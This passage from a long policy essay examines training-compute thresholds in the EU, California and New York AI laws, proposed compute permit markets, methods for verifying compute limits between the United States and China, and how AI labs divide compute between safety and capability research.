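Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, which is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 989 trillion operations a second, and a utilisation of around 40%. These figures give a total of 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16% more than the first method. Time lost to interruptions may explain part of the difference.

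The two methods use different records, like the two ways of calculating a country's emissions from fuel, so a developer that understated its training data would also have to explain what its chips were doing for the remaining hours. But an outsider who knows only the chip-hours has to guess the utilisation. In a European Commission example described in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, 370,000 H100 hours amount to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 50%. At 35%, the same hours would amount to 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

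Calculating training compute from a model's parameters and training tokens also requires agreed rules. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct count is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who counted all the parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

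### What the laws require

The figures in the table come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the National Law Review for California, and Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, for the EU's fines.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
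| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

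Llama 3.1 is above the European threshold and below the American ones. At the same utilisation, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 70 million H100 hours, or 16,000 chips running for six months.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, and must explain how it estimated the compute, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how a developer can contest a model's classification, and the Commission can also classify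 models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them if they don't follow it. An earlier version would also have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

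New York's RAISE Act covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026 (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). By mid-November, the state had opened registration for large developers and its attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

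The United States has no national threshold. An executive order by President Biden in October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That December he told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The state thresholds may therefore not last either.

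The EU has begun enforcement with questions. On 24 August 2026 its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter from three campaign groups, which complains that the law's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. (Inspections and checks built into the chips could help with compute.)

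### Why the threshold doesn't measure safety effort

In all these laws, compute determines which developers have duties, but it doesn't measure how well they carry them out. A developer that tests its model for six months and one that tests for a week could both have trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a developer cuts its next run from 4 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, its duties stay the same, but a cut from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 0.9 × 10²⁶ could free it from the American laws altogether.

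American rules on industrial emissions also have a reporting threshold, but the threshold and the report use the same unit. A site that emits at least 25,000 tonnes a year generally has to report how many tonnes it emits. An AI developer above the compute threshold reports policies, test results and incidents, which nobody can add up or compare with a target.

The reports are also of limited use for detecting free-riding between countries. New York requires developers to publish their frameworks and a summary of their risk assessments for each new model. But incident reports and summaries of internal risks go to a state office, and the public can't obtain them under freedom of information law. The office may share them with other government bodies, but it has no duty to tell a foreign government whether a company is skimping on safety.

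### The case for compute

An operation is as good a unit as a tonne of emissions. It means the same in California and in China. Before training begins, a developer can estimate the number of operations from just the planned size of the model and its training data. This gives regulators time to prepare, whereas evaluations have to wait until there is a model to test.

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's capabilities but considers it the most suitable measure at present. It decided that it couldn't precisely list the abilities that make a model general-purpose, so it used training compute, which combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can easily calculate.

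A compute threshold also exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes four institutions to govern advanced AI, argues that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and that each does so once or twice a year. It proposes raising the threshold over time to keep the number of affected models small.

Developers have little reason to game a threshold that leads only to paperwork. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. Few companies would accept a worse model to avoid publishing a framework. A treaty that banned runs above a certain size would give them much more reason to evade it.

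### How the link with capability weakens

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. The table applies both rates to a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the start of 2025.

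| Start of year | Compute needed if it halves every 8 months | Compute needed if efficiency rises fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2027 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2028 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

An ability that once required a training run at the American threshold would thus need less compute than the European threshold, which is ten times lower, in 20 to 27 months. In January 2026, the programmer Andrej Karpathy trained a model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 for roughly $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The cost in this small example fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which suggests a similar pace, though part of the fall comes from cheaper computing. Progress may be slower for small developers. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of the gains since 2012 depend on scale, so they benefit large models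 much more than small ones.

More compute doesn't always mean a more capable model, even within one company. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier and was less capable overall.

Legislators have reason to raise a fixed compute threshold over time, because it covers more models as companies buy more chips. They also have reason to lower it, because models below the threshold become more dangerous as algorithms improve. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definition of a "frontier model", according to ZwillGen, but no revised threshold can solve both problems.

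Developers can also make a model much more capable with a little extra training. DeepSeek made its R1 model, released in January 2025, by training V3 to reason through problems step by step. This took about 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million that V3 had needed, but raised the model's score on an American mathematics competition from 39% to 80%. California and New York count such training towards their thresholds, but an extra 5% rarely takes a model across one. In the EU, a company that modifies another's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If a different company had turned V3 into R1, it would have used far less than a third.

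Compute that a model uses while answering doesn't count toward the threshold. An early version of R1 scored 71% on the competition with one attempt at each question, and 87% when it made 64 attempts and gave its most common answer. Dangerous abilities can also improve this way. In 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that models got up to 59% further through simulated cyberattacks when they could use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million. Users can pay for this extra compute long after the developer has filed its report.

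Finally, a small model can learn from the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. DeepSeek trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples that its larger models had helped to produce. The small model scored 56% on the same competition, better than V3. Its training took roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, including the earlier training of the model it started from. Distillation may also happen without the consent of the large model's owner. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

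New York's legislators saw this problem. Their 2025 bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, as Willkie (2025) explains. The final law has no such clause. Even the bill's clause would not have covered a small model like DeepSeek's, which probably cost thousands of dollars to distil.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes applying rules for the most advanced AI to large developers as a whole instead of to particular models. Such rules could cover a large company's distilled and unreleased models, whatever their training compute. They would still miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model from someone else's, as a compute threshold probably would too.

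### Permits for compute

All these laws leave developers free to use as much compute as they like. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, economist Joel Christoph proposes limiting the total, with the EU's carbon market as his model. Since 2005 the EU has capped the emissions of power stations and factories, issued permits up to the cap, and let companies trade them. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare permits. Emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by about 47%, though cheaper renewable energy and other policies also contributed.

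In Christoph's version, a regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes and caps their combined compute for a given period. Developers need tradable permits for these runs. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse. Their results determine a risk multiplier, so a developer with better results needs fewer permits for the same compute. Random audits and rising penalties deter cheating, and money from permit auctions pays for audits and safety work, including in poorer countries.

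Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits a year, each covering 10²⁵ FLOP and selling for $5 million. Developers A and B each plan a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would need 40 permits at a multiplier of 1.

| | Multiplier | Permits needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with strong safeguards | 0.8 | 32 | $160 million |
| B, with weak safeguards | 1.5 | 60 | $300 million |
| B, after improving its safeguards | 1.0 | 40 | $200 million |

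Improving saves B $100 million, so B will improve if doing so costs less than that. The proposal's main attraction is that it makes safety effort profitable even for a developer that doesn't care about safety.

But A and B use the same amount of compute, so the whole difference between their bills comes from the evaluations. If B could raise its scores for $20 million by training its model on the likely test questions, it would get the same discount, come out $80 million ahead and be no safer. Its undeserved discount would also free 20 permits, enough for another developer with a multiplier of 1 to train with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Bad evaluations would therefore weaken the cap as well as reward the wrong effort. Compute is easy to count, but the system works only if evaluators can measure risk reduction, which is the problem that compute was supposed to avoid. (How far evaluations can do this is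 a question of its own.)

The Paris rules also use a multiplier, to convert methane to carbon dioxide equivalent, but it is the same for every country, and no government can improve it by preparing for a test. Christoph compares his multiplier to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans, but that precedent is less encouraging than he suggests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks had to hold only a fifth as much capital against top-rated mortgage securities as against ordinary company loans, and many of those securities turned out to be very risky.

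Timing is also a problem, because a developer needs to know how many permits to buy before training, but evaluators can't test a model before it exists. They could use the previous model's results, but those may miss new dangers. Or the regulator could determine how many permits the developer owes after training, as carbon markets do after each year's emissions, but by then the developer would already have the model.

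Permit trading is also harder to apply to compute than to carbon dioxide. If one factory sells another a permit for a tonne of carbon dioxide, the total harm stays about the same. With compute, the total risk may depend on how the compute is divided among models. Ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each use as much compute as one of 10²⁶, but the single large model may have dangerous abilities that none of the ten has. A developer that bought its rivals' permits could therefore increase the risk without exceeding the cap. The regulator could require more permits per operation for larger runs, but it would need to know how quickly risk grows with size.

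Penalties would also have to be much larger than those in current laws. If B hid its whole run, it would save $300 million. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 billion for B to lose money on average. The EU caps fines at 3% of turnover, which exceeds $1.5 billion only for companies with turnover above $50 billion. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million.

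Christoph accepts that compute isn't the same as harm, and that developers might split their training runs to stay below the threshold. He argues that imperfect prices are better than none. This is plausible if evaluators can at least tell very careless developers from careful ones. A few broad multiplier bands, with the largest discounts reserved for safeguards that evaluators can test directly, would probably be safer than a finely graded score.

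Other permit schemes avoid the multiplier because they have different goals. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes capping only the compute that companies use to answer customers, because a cap on training might hold back research. The scheme is meant to promote efficiency and would do little about a dangerous model that its developer never sold. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap the production of compute and robots, sell tradable permits to build them, and share the revenue among citizens. Inspectors could count new chips without deciding which training runs are high-stakes. But a careful developer would pay as much for a permit as a careless one, so the price would restrain growth without rewarding safety effort.

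## Checking compute between rival states

An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training would need checks that work even when a government helps to hide a breach. The European and American compute thresholds rely mostly on developers' own reports, and a state can punish developers that lie. No higher authority can punish the United States or China, so each would want its own evidence of how the other uses its chips. That evidence is hard to collect without also learning military and commercial secrets.

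### Accounting for every chip-hour

The most detailed scheme is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND. They propose compute accounting, which means tracing all large-scale compute to declared uses until nothing remains unexplained. Each state declares its large clusters of AI chips and what it does with them. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips, running for several months, so most universities and small companies are exempt. The other state, or an international agency, then makes four checks:

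1. **Truth.** Did the chips really do what the declaration says?
2. **Compliance.** Do the declared models, data and code follow the rules, for example by passing required tests?
3. **Leftover compute.** Did the declared chips also do something undeclared?
4. **Hidden chips.** Does the state have large clusters that it didn't declare?

A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever breach is hardest to detect. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden clusters, the effective detection probability is 20%. In the five-party example, a 20% probability was enough to sustain cooperation when a breach could be detected within a year, but not when detection took two years.

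Compute that inspectors can't account for is a problem because the totals are so large. Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 H100 chips all year, or 876 million chip-hours. If inspectors can measure this to within 5%, they could miss about 44 million chip-hours, more than the roughly 31 million Meta used to train Llama 3.1. The same percentage error also covers more compute as data centres grow. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

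### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers. Each could in principle make all four checks, so one layer could catch what another missed.

| Layer | How it works | How ready it was in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Basic versions existed, but skilled attackers could probably break them |
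| Network taps | Devices record a sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions needed redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips worked | Needed new devices, tests and secure computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report breaches safely, perhaps for a reward | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable with little preparation |
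| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal breaches | Already in use, with uncertain results |

Records kept by the chips would be the most precise, because the chips handle the code and data directly. Some chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties send encrypted information to a program that both have read. The chip runs only that program, so neither party sees the other's information, and then signs the result.

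But an inspecting state would have to trust chips that its rival controls and may have designed. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Engineers usually can't fix a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Sensors avoid part of this problem, because inspectors can add them to existing data centres. They show roughly how much work the chips did, but not whether the declaration describes that work truthfully. To check this, inspectors could repeat parts of the work. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick an interval at random, rerun the training from the copy saved at its start, and check whether the result approximately matches the next copy. If a tenth of the intervals were false and inspectors repeated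 20, they would pick at least one false interval about 88% of the time. A determined state might prepare false records that pass this test, and researchers don't yet have a complete solution to that.

The repeated calculations need a computer that neither side can misuse. In Baker and colleagues' design, the inspecting state supplies and operates it, while the inspected state controls the building and limits what information leaves.

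The layers that rely on people are simpler. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its first Gemini models. Suppose a secret project needs 50 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it in a year. The chance that at least one of them exposes it that year is about 64%. With 10 people, the chance is about 18%. A government would choose loyal staff, which would lower both figures. A secret project will also need fewer people as AI takes over more research.

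Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident in all six layers, but that a cheater could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. They suggest that inspectors who find ambiguous evidence first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand that a cluster pause. This would reduce the harm from false alarms.

### Following the chips

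*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, covers many of the same methods but emphasizes physical access more. Most of the technical methods need years of development, while inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, whereas a state could spread a training run over many small sites. A chip could also help to prove its location by answering signals from servers in known places. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This works only if nobody can extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer from elsewhere.

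They also consider slowing the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Groups training a large model together must repeatedly exchange updates to its parameters. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one full exchange at two bytes per parameter is 810 gigabytes. A thousand-word answer to a customer is only a few kilobytes. A slow connection would therefore let the chips serve customers but make it hard to use them in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to the developer's code.

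These methods all measure compute, although Scher and Thiergart would prefer to measure something closer to safety. Their ideal agreement might allow a model only if its developer had an approved safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. They use a limit on training compute as a proxy because, they say, AI safety is too poorly understood for them to work out how states would check this. Baker and colleagues likewise warn that proving a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations doesn't prove that the limit was sensible.

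### A draft treaty with numbers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turn this approach into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think AI that is smarter than humans at every task is likely to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join. The training costs in the table assume $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation.

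| What the treaty limits | Suggested limit | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | 700,000 H100 hours, or about $1.4 million |
| Training runs | Approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | From 7,000 H100 hours, or about $14,000 |
| Chips outside monitored sites | Computing power of 16 H100 chips | About $500,000 to buy in 2025 |

The ban would begin at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Training Llama 3.1 took 38 times that much compute. Sixteen H100 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small unmonitored group of chips could hardly break the ban alone. But it could pass 10²² FLOP, where the approval rule begins, in 18 days, so the limit on chips does little to enforce that rule.

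Power meters couldn't enforce a ban on training runs as small as 10²⁴ FLOP at a large site. Such a run uses less than a thousandth of what 100,000 H100 chips can do in a year, far below any realistic measurement error. Even 128 chips with slow outside connections could complete one in about seven and a half months. Scher and colleagues would therefore start by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, so they can tell whether the chips are training a model or answering users. Secure features in the chips might later do some of this checking.

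Because better algorithms would weaken the limits, the treaty also restricts research that makes AI more capable. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could watch for breaches through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training uses approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm might come from forbidden research. This part of the treaty has no unit like the FLOP, and officials would often have to judge whether research was dangerous.

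Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but acknowledge that governments lacked the political will to adopt it. Political will is especially important because the treaty's low limits require far more intrusive inspection than a ban on only the largest runs.

### What outsiders can see without permission

States already know something about each other's compute, because satellite images of AI data centres show their cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group estimates a site's capacity:

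1. **Cooling.** Analysts count the cooling units and fans and measure their size.
2. **Power.** A model based on hundreds of cooling products estimates how much heat the equipment can remove, and therefore how much power the computers can use.
3. **Chips.** Analysts infer which chips the owner probably installed, and divide the power by what each chip and its supporting equipment need.

The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, based on its seven cooling towers. This almost exactly matches the figure implied by a permit. Product specifications suggest that estimates could be off by as much as a factor of two in either direction. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Accurate estimates depend on identifying the equipment correctly. When analysts mistook one kind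 of cooler for another at a Microsoft site, they got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 170 megawatts of computing equipment in August 2026, with the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips. If the estimate is within a factor of 1.4, the power supply is between about 120 and 240 megawatts. To judge whether buildings were operating, analysts relied partly on the coloured streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images and, in one case, on cars parked outside. The site has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

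Chip sales provide a check on the total. Epoch AI compares the sites in its database with chip sales, and estimates that those sites held 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. The database leaves out many older and smaller sites, so the rest isn't necessarily secret. But an outsider with this evidence couldn't rule out a large undeclared cluster, though spy agencies can presumably do better.

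Satellite images still can't show what the chips are computing. At 40% utilisation, Horinger could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours, and one of 10²⁶ in about five weeks. It may even be unclear who is using a data centre. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user, and says that many such rental arrangements are secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts China's compute in H100-equivalents, and argues that the United States needs something like a "know your customer" scheme to find out how China uses it.

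### Why states refuse inspections

Inspectors could find out much more about a rival's compute, but what they learn might help their own government in a conflict. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating without exposing a state to attack.

Their model starts with a deal in which one state promises not to arm, and the other relies on spies and satellites to check. Let λ be the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, k its cost, and G what the state would gain by succeeding instead of facing the punishment for cheating. As in the repeated game, p is the detection probability and δ the weight on the next round. S is the largest reward that the other state can offer for compliance. A deal is possible if

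δ[λ + (1 − λ)p]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the reward the cheater expects to lose, either because its arming succeeds and becomes obvious or because the other state detects it first. If δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05, S = 1 and G = 5, spies and satellites must detect cheating at least 38% of the time. If G rises to 8, that minimum rises to 72%. A country that expects a lasting advantage from winning an AI race would have a high G.

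If spies and satellites can't detect cheating reliably enough, a state can let its rival's inspectors in. Inspections raise the chance of catching cheating, but they may also show the rival where to attack or which forces are weak. No deal is possible if the access needed to deter cheating also makes it worthwhile for the inspecting state to break the deal and use what it has learned.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three historical cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow its government, not because it had anything to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful limits of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most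 agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

The warship example suggests a simpler AI agreement that limits the total power capacity of large data centres. Governments could check compliance mainly through satellite images and chip sales, without inspecting a rival's code. But unless they could measure capacity much more accurately than Epoch AI, errors in their estimates would leave room for considerable cheating. The limit would also restrict compute for medicine, safety research and ordinary customers as much as compute for dangerous models.

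### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that better technology may not solve this problem. It considers an agreement that allows large training runs but requires states to declare them in advance. To check compliance, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and when they are busy. The same data could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis. Better analysis would reveal more about these activities as well as about compliance.

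Suppose the inspecting state wants a 50% chance of detecting a breach, and the inspected state will tolerate 20 units of leaked secrets. Each inspection adds 10 percentage points of detection and leaks 3 units, so five inspections are enough and leak 15 units. New software raises detection to 12.5 points per inspection and leakage to 6 units. Four inspections are now enough, but they leak 24 units, so the inspected state refuses.

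In Daley's account, the two sides can then get into a vicious circle. Fear of espionage leads the inspected state to provide less data. Opponents of the agreement in the other country point to the resulting uncertainty and demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The number depended on how much risk each government would accept, so scientists couldn't settle it. The treaty signed that year didn't ban underground tests, which were the hardest to distinguish from earthquakes.

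Tim Fist, interviewed by the Center for Humane Technology, draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. He says a network of about 300 monitoring stations made the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty possible, and that no signatory has tested since. The treaty has not entered into force, but his example still limits how far Daley's argument applies. A seismometer far from a test site can detect an explosion without revealing how the bomb works. Better monitoring probably helps when it reveals little besides the violation, but may do harm when it also exposes everything around it.

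Daley draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) to explain why some technologies are easier to monitor than others. Missile silos are visible and have one purpose, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI chips in large data centres are easy to find, like silos, but they have many legitimate uses, like fermenters.

### Checks that disclose very little

The strongest reply to Daley is that a check can be designed to disclose only its result. With Confidential Computing or a jointly secured computer, inspectors might learn whether a training run stayed below the limit without seeing the model, the data or the code. One yes-or-no answer a month about each of 100 data centres would give them 150 bytes a year. The parameters of Llama 3.1 take up about 810 billion bytes, so nobody could steal such a model through the answers.

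A test in August 2026 showed that part of this already works. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested a Google model with questions that Google couldn't see, while Google kept the model's parameters secret from AVERI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Both organizations approved the code beforehand, which ran in a secure area of Google's computers. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

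But Google was a willing participant, and a rival government might not trust the other side's hardware. Daley also notes that earlier research on minimising disclosure covered only six limited tasks and didn't show that the methods would withstand a hostile state. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a pattern over time, especially to someone who also has satellite images and data on power use. He would require inspectors to test in advance what each check would reveal, and would let the inspected state see what the inspectors collected and kept.

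The checks also have to be fast. A site the size of Horinger could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP between two quarterly reports. The model would exist before the second report arrived, and the state might already have copied it.

### What governments agreed and proposed in 2026

Governments have so far agreed mainly to talk. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China decided to begin new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September they announced a regular dialogue, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither announcement set a limit on compute or chips.

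Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). No one could check such a commitment until the two governments agreed what counts as control. For example, having a person approve every decision without reading it might count under one definition but not another.

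On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote during its G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal is closer to monitoring, reporting and verification than the American and Chinese statements are, but it doesn't include a quantity for the checks to measure.

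Incidents are the only thing in these plans that governments could easily count, but the count would be hard to interpret. A country that reported 20 incidents might be more dangerous than one that reported five, or just more honest. Using the count to judge compliance would also give both countries a reason to report less, which would make the incident channel less useful in an emergency.

The US–China dialogue could still prepare for an agreement that names a quantity. Daley suggests that experts from rival states test monitoring methods together before their governments take firm positions. A group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and the test-ban treaty later adopted many of their ideas. That work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI experts would have to work in much shorter cycles.

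## Dividing a laboratory's compute between safety and capability work

Limits on training compute give regulators a measure of a model's size, but little information about how careful its developer has been. Some companies have come closer to counting safety effort by stating what share of their compute goes to safety work, and what share goes to serving customers or to capability research, which makes models more powerful. These shares are hard to compare because they depend on what each company counts as safety work and what total it divides by.

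### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over four years (Li Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026).

In May 2024 *Fortune* reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team had never received anything close to the 20% of compute it had been promised. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, and that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20% or divide it among the four years of the pledge. Both heads of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

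Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised compute would have become a smaller share of the company's total, because it was a fifth of what OpenAI had in 2023 and the company was growing fast. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that spending on compute has risen about threefold a year at OpenAI and about fourfold at Anthropic. Spending isn't the same as computing power, but if OpenAI's compute also tripled every year, the promised share would fall from 20% to about 7% after one year.

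| July | Total compute | Share for safety if the team keeps 20 units throughout | Share for safety if it gets 5 units a year for four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

A promise to spend a fixed amount of compute on safety gets easier to keep as a laboratory's total compute grows, whereas a promise to keep emissions 20% below their 1990 level gets harder to keep as the economy grows. Outsiders couldn't have checked OpenAI's pledge of compute for safety work, because the company didn't publish how much compute it had secured or how much its safety team used.

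### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026, Anthropic published a figure for how it divides its compute, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down together. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

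Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety research, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because it didn't count work that improves both safety and capability as safety research, and it left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are models that screen for misuse.

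The 6% is a share of research compute, so safety's share of the company's total compute is smaller. Gan cites company accounts in which serving paying customers made up at most 27–38% of Anthropic's spending on compute. If research made up the remaining 62–73%, safety research used about 4% of the total.

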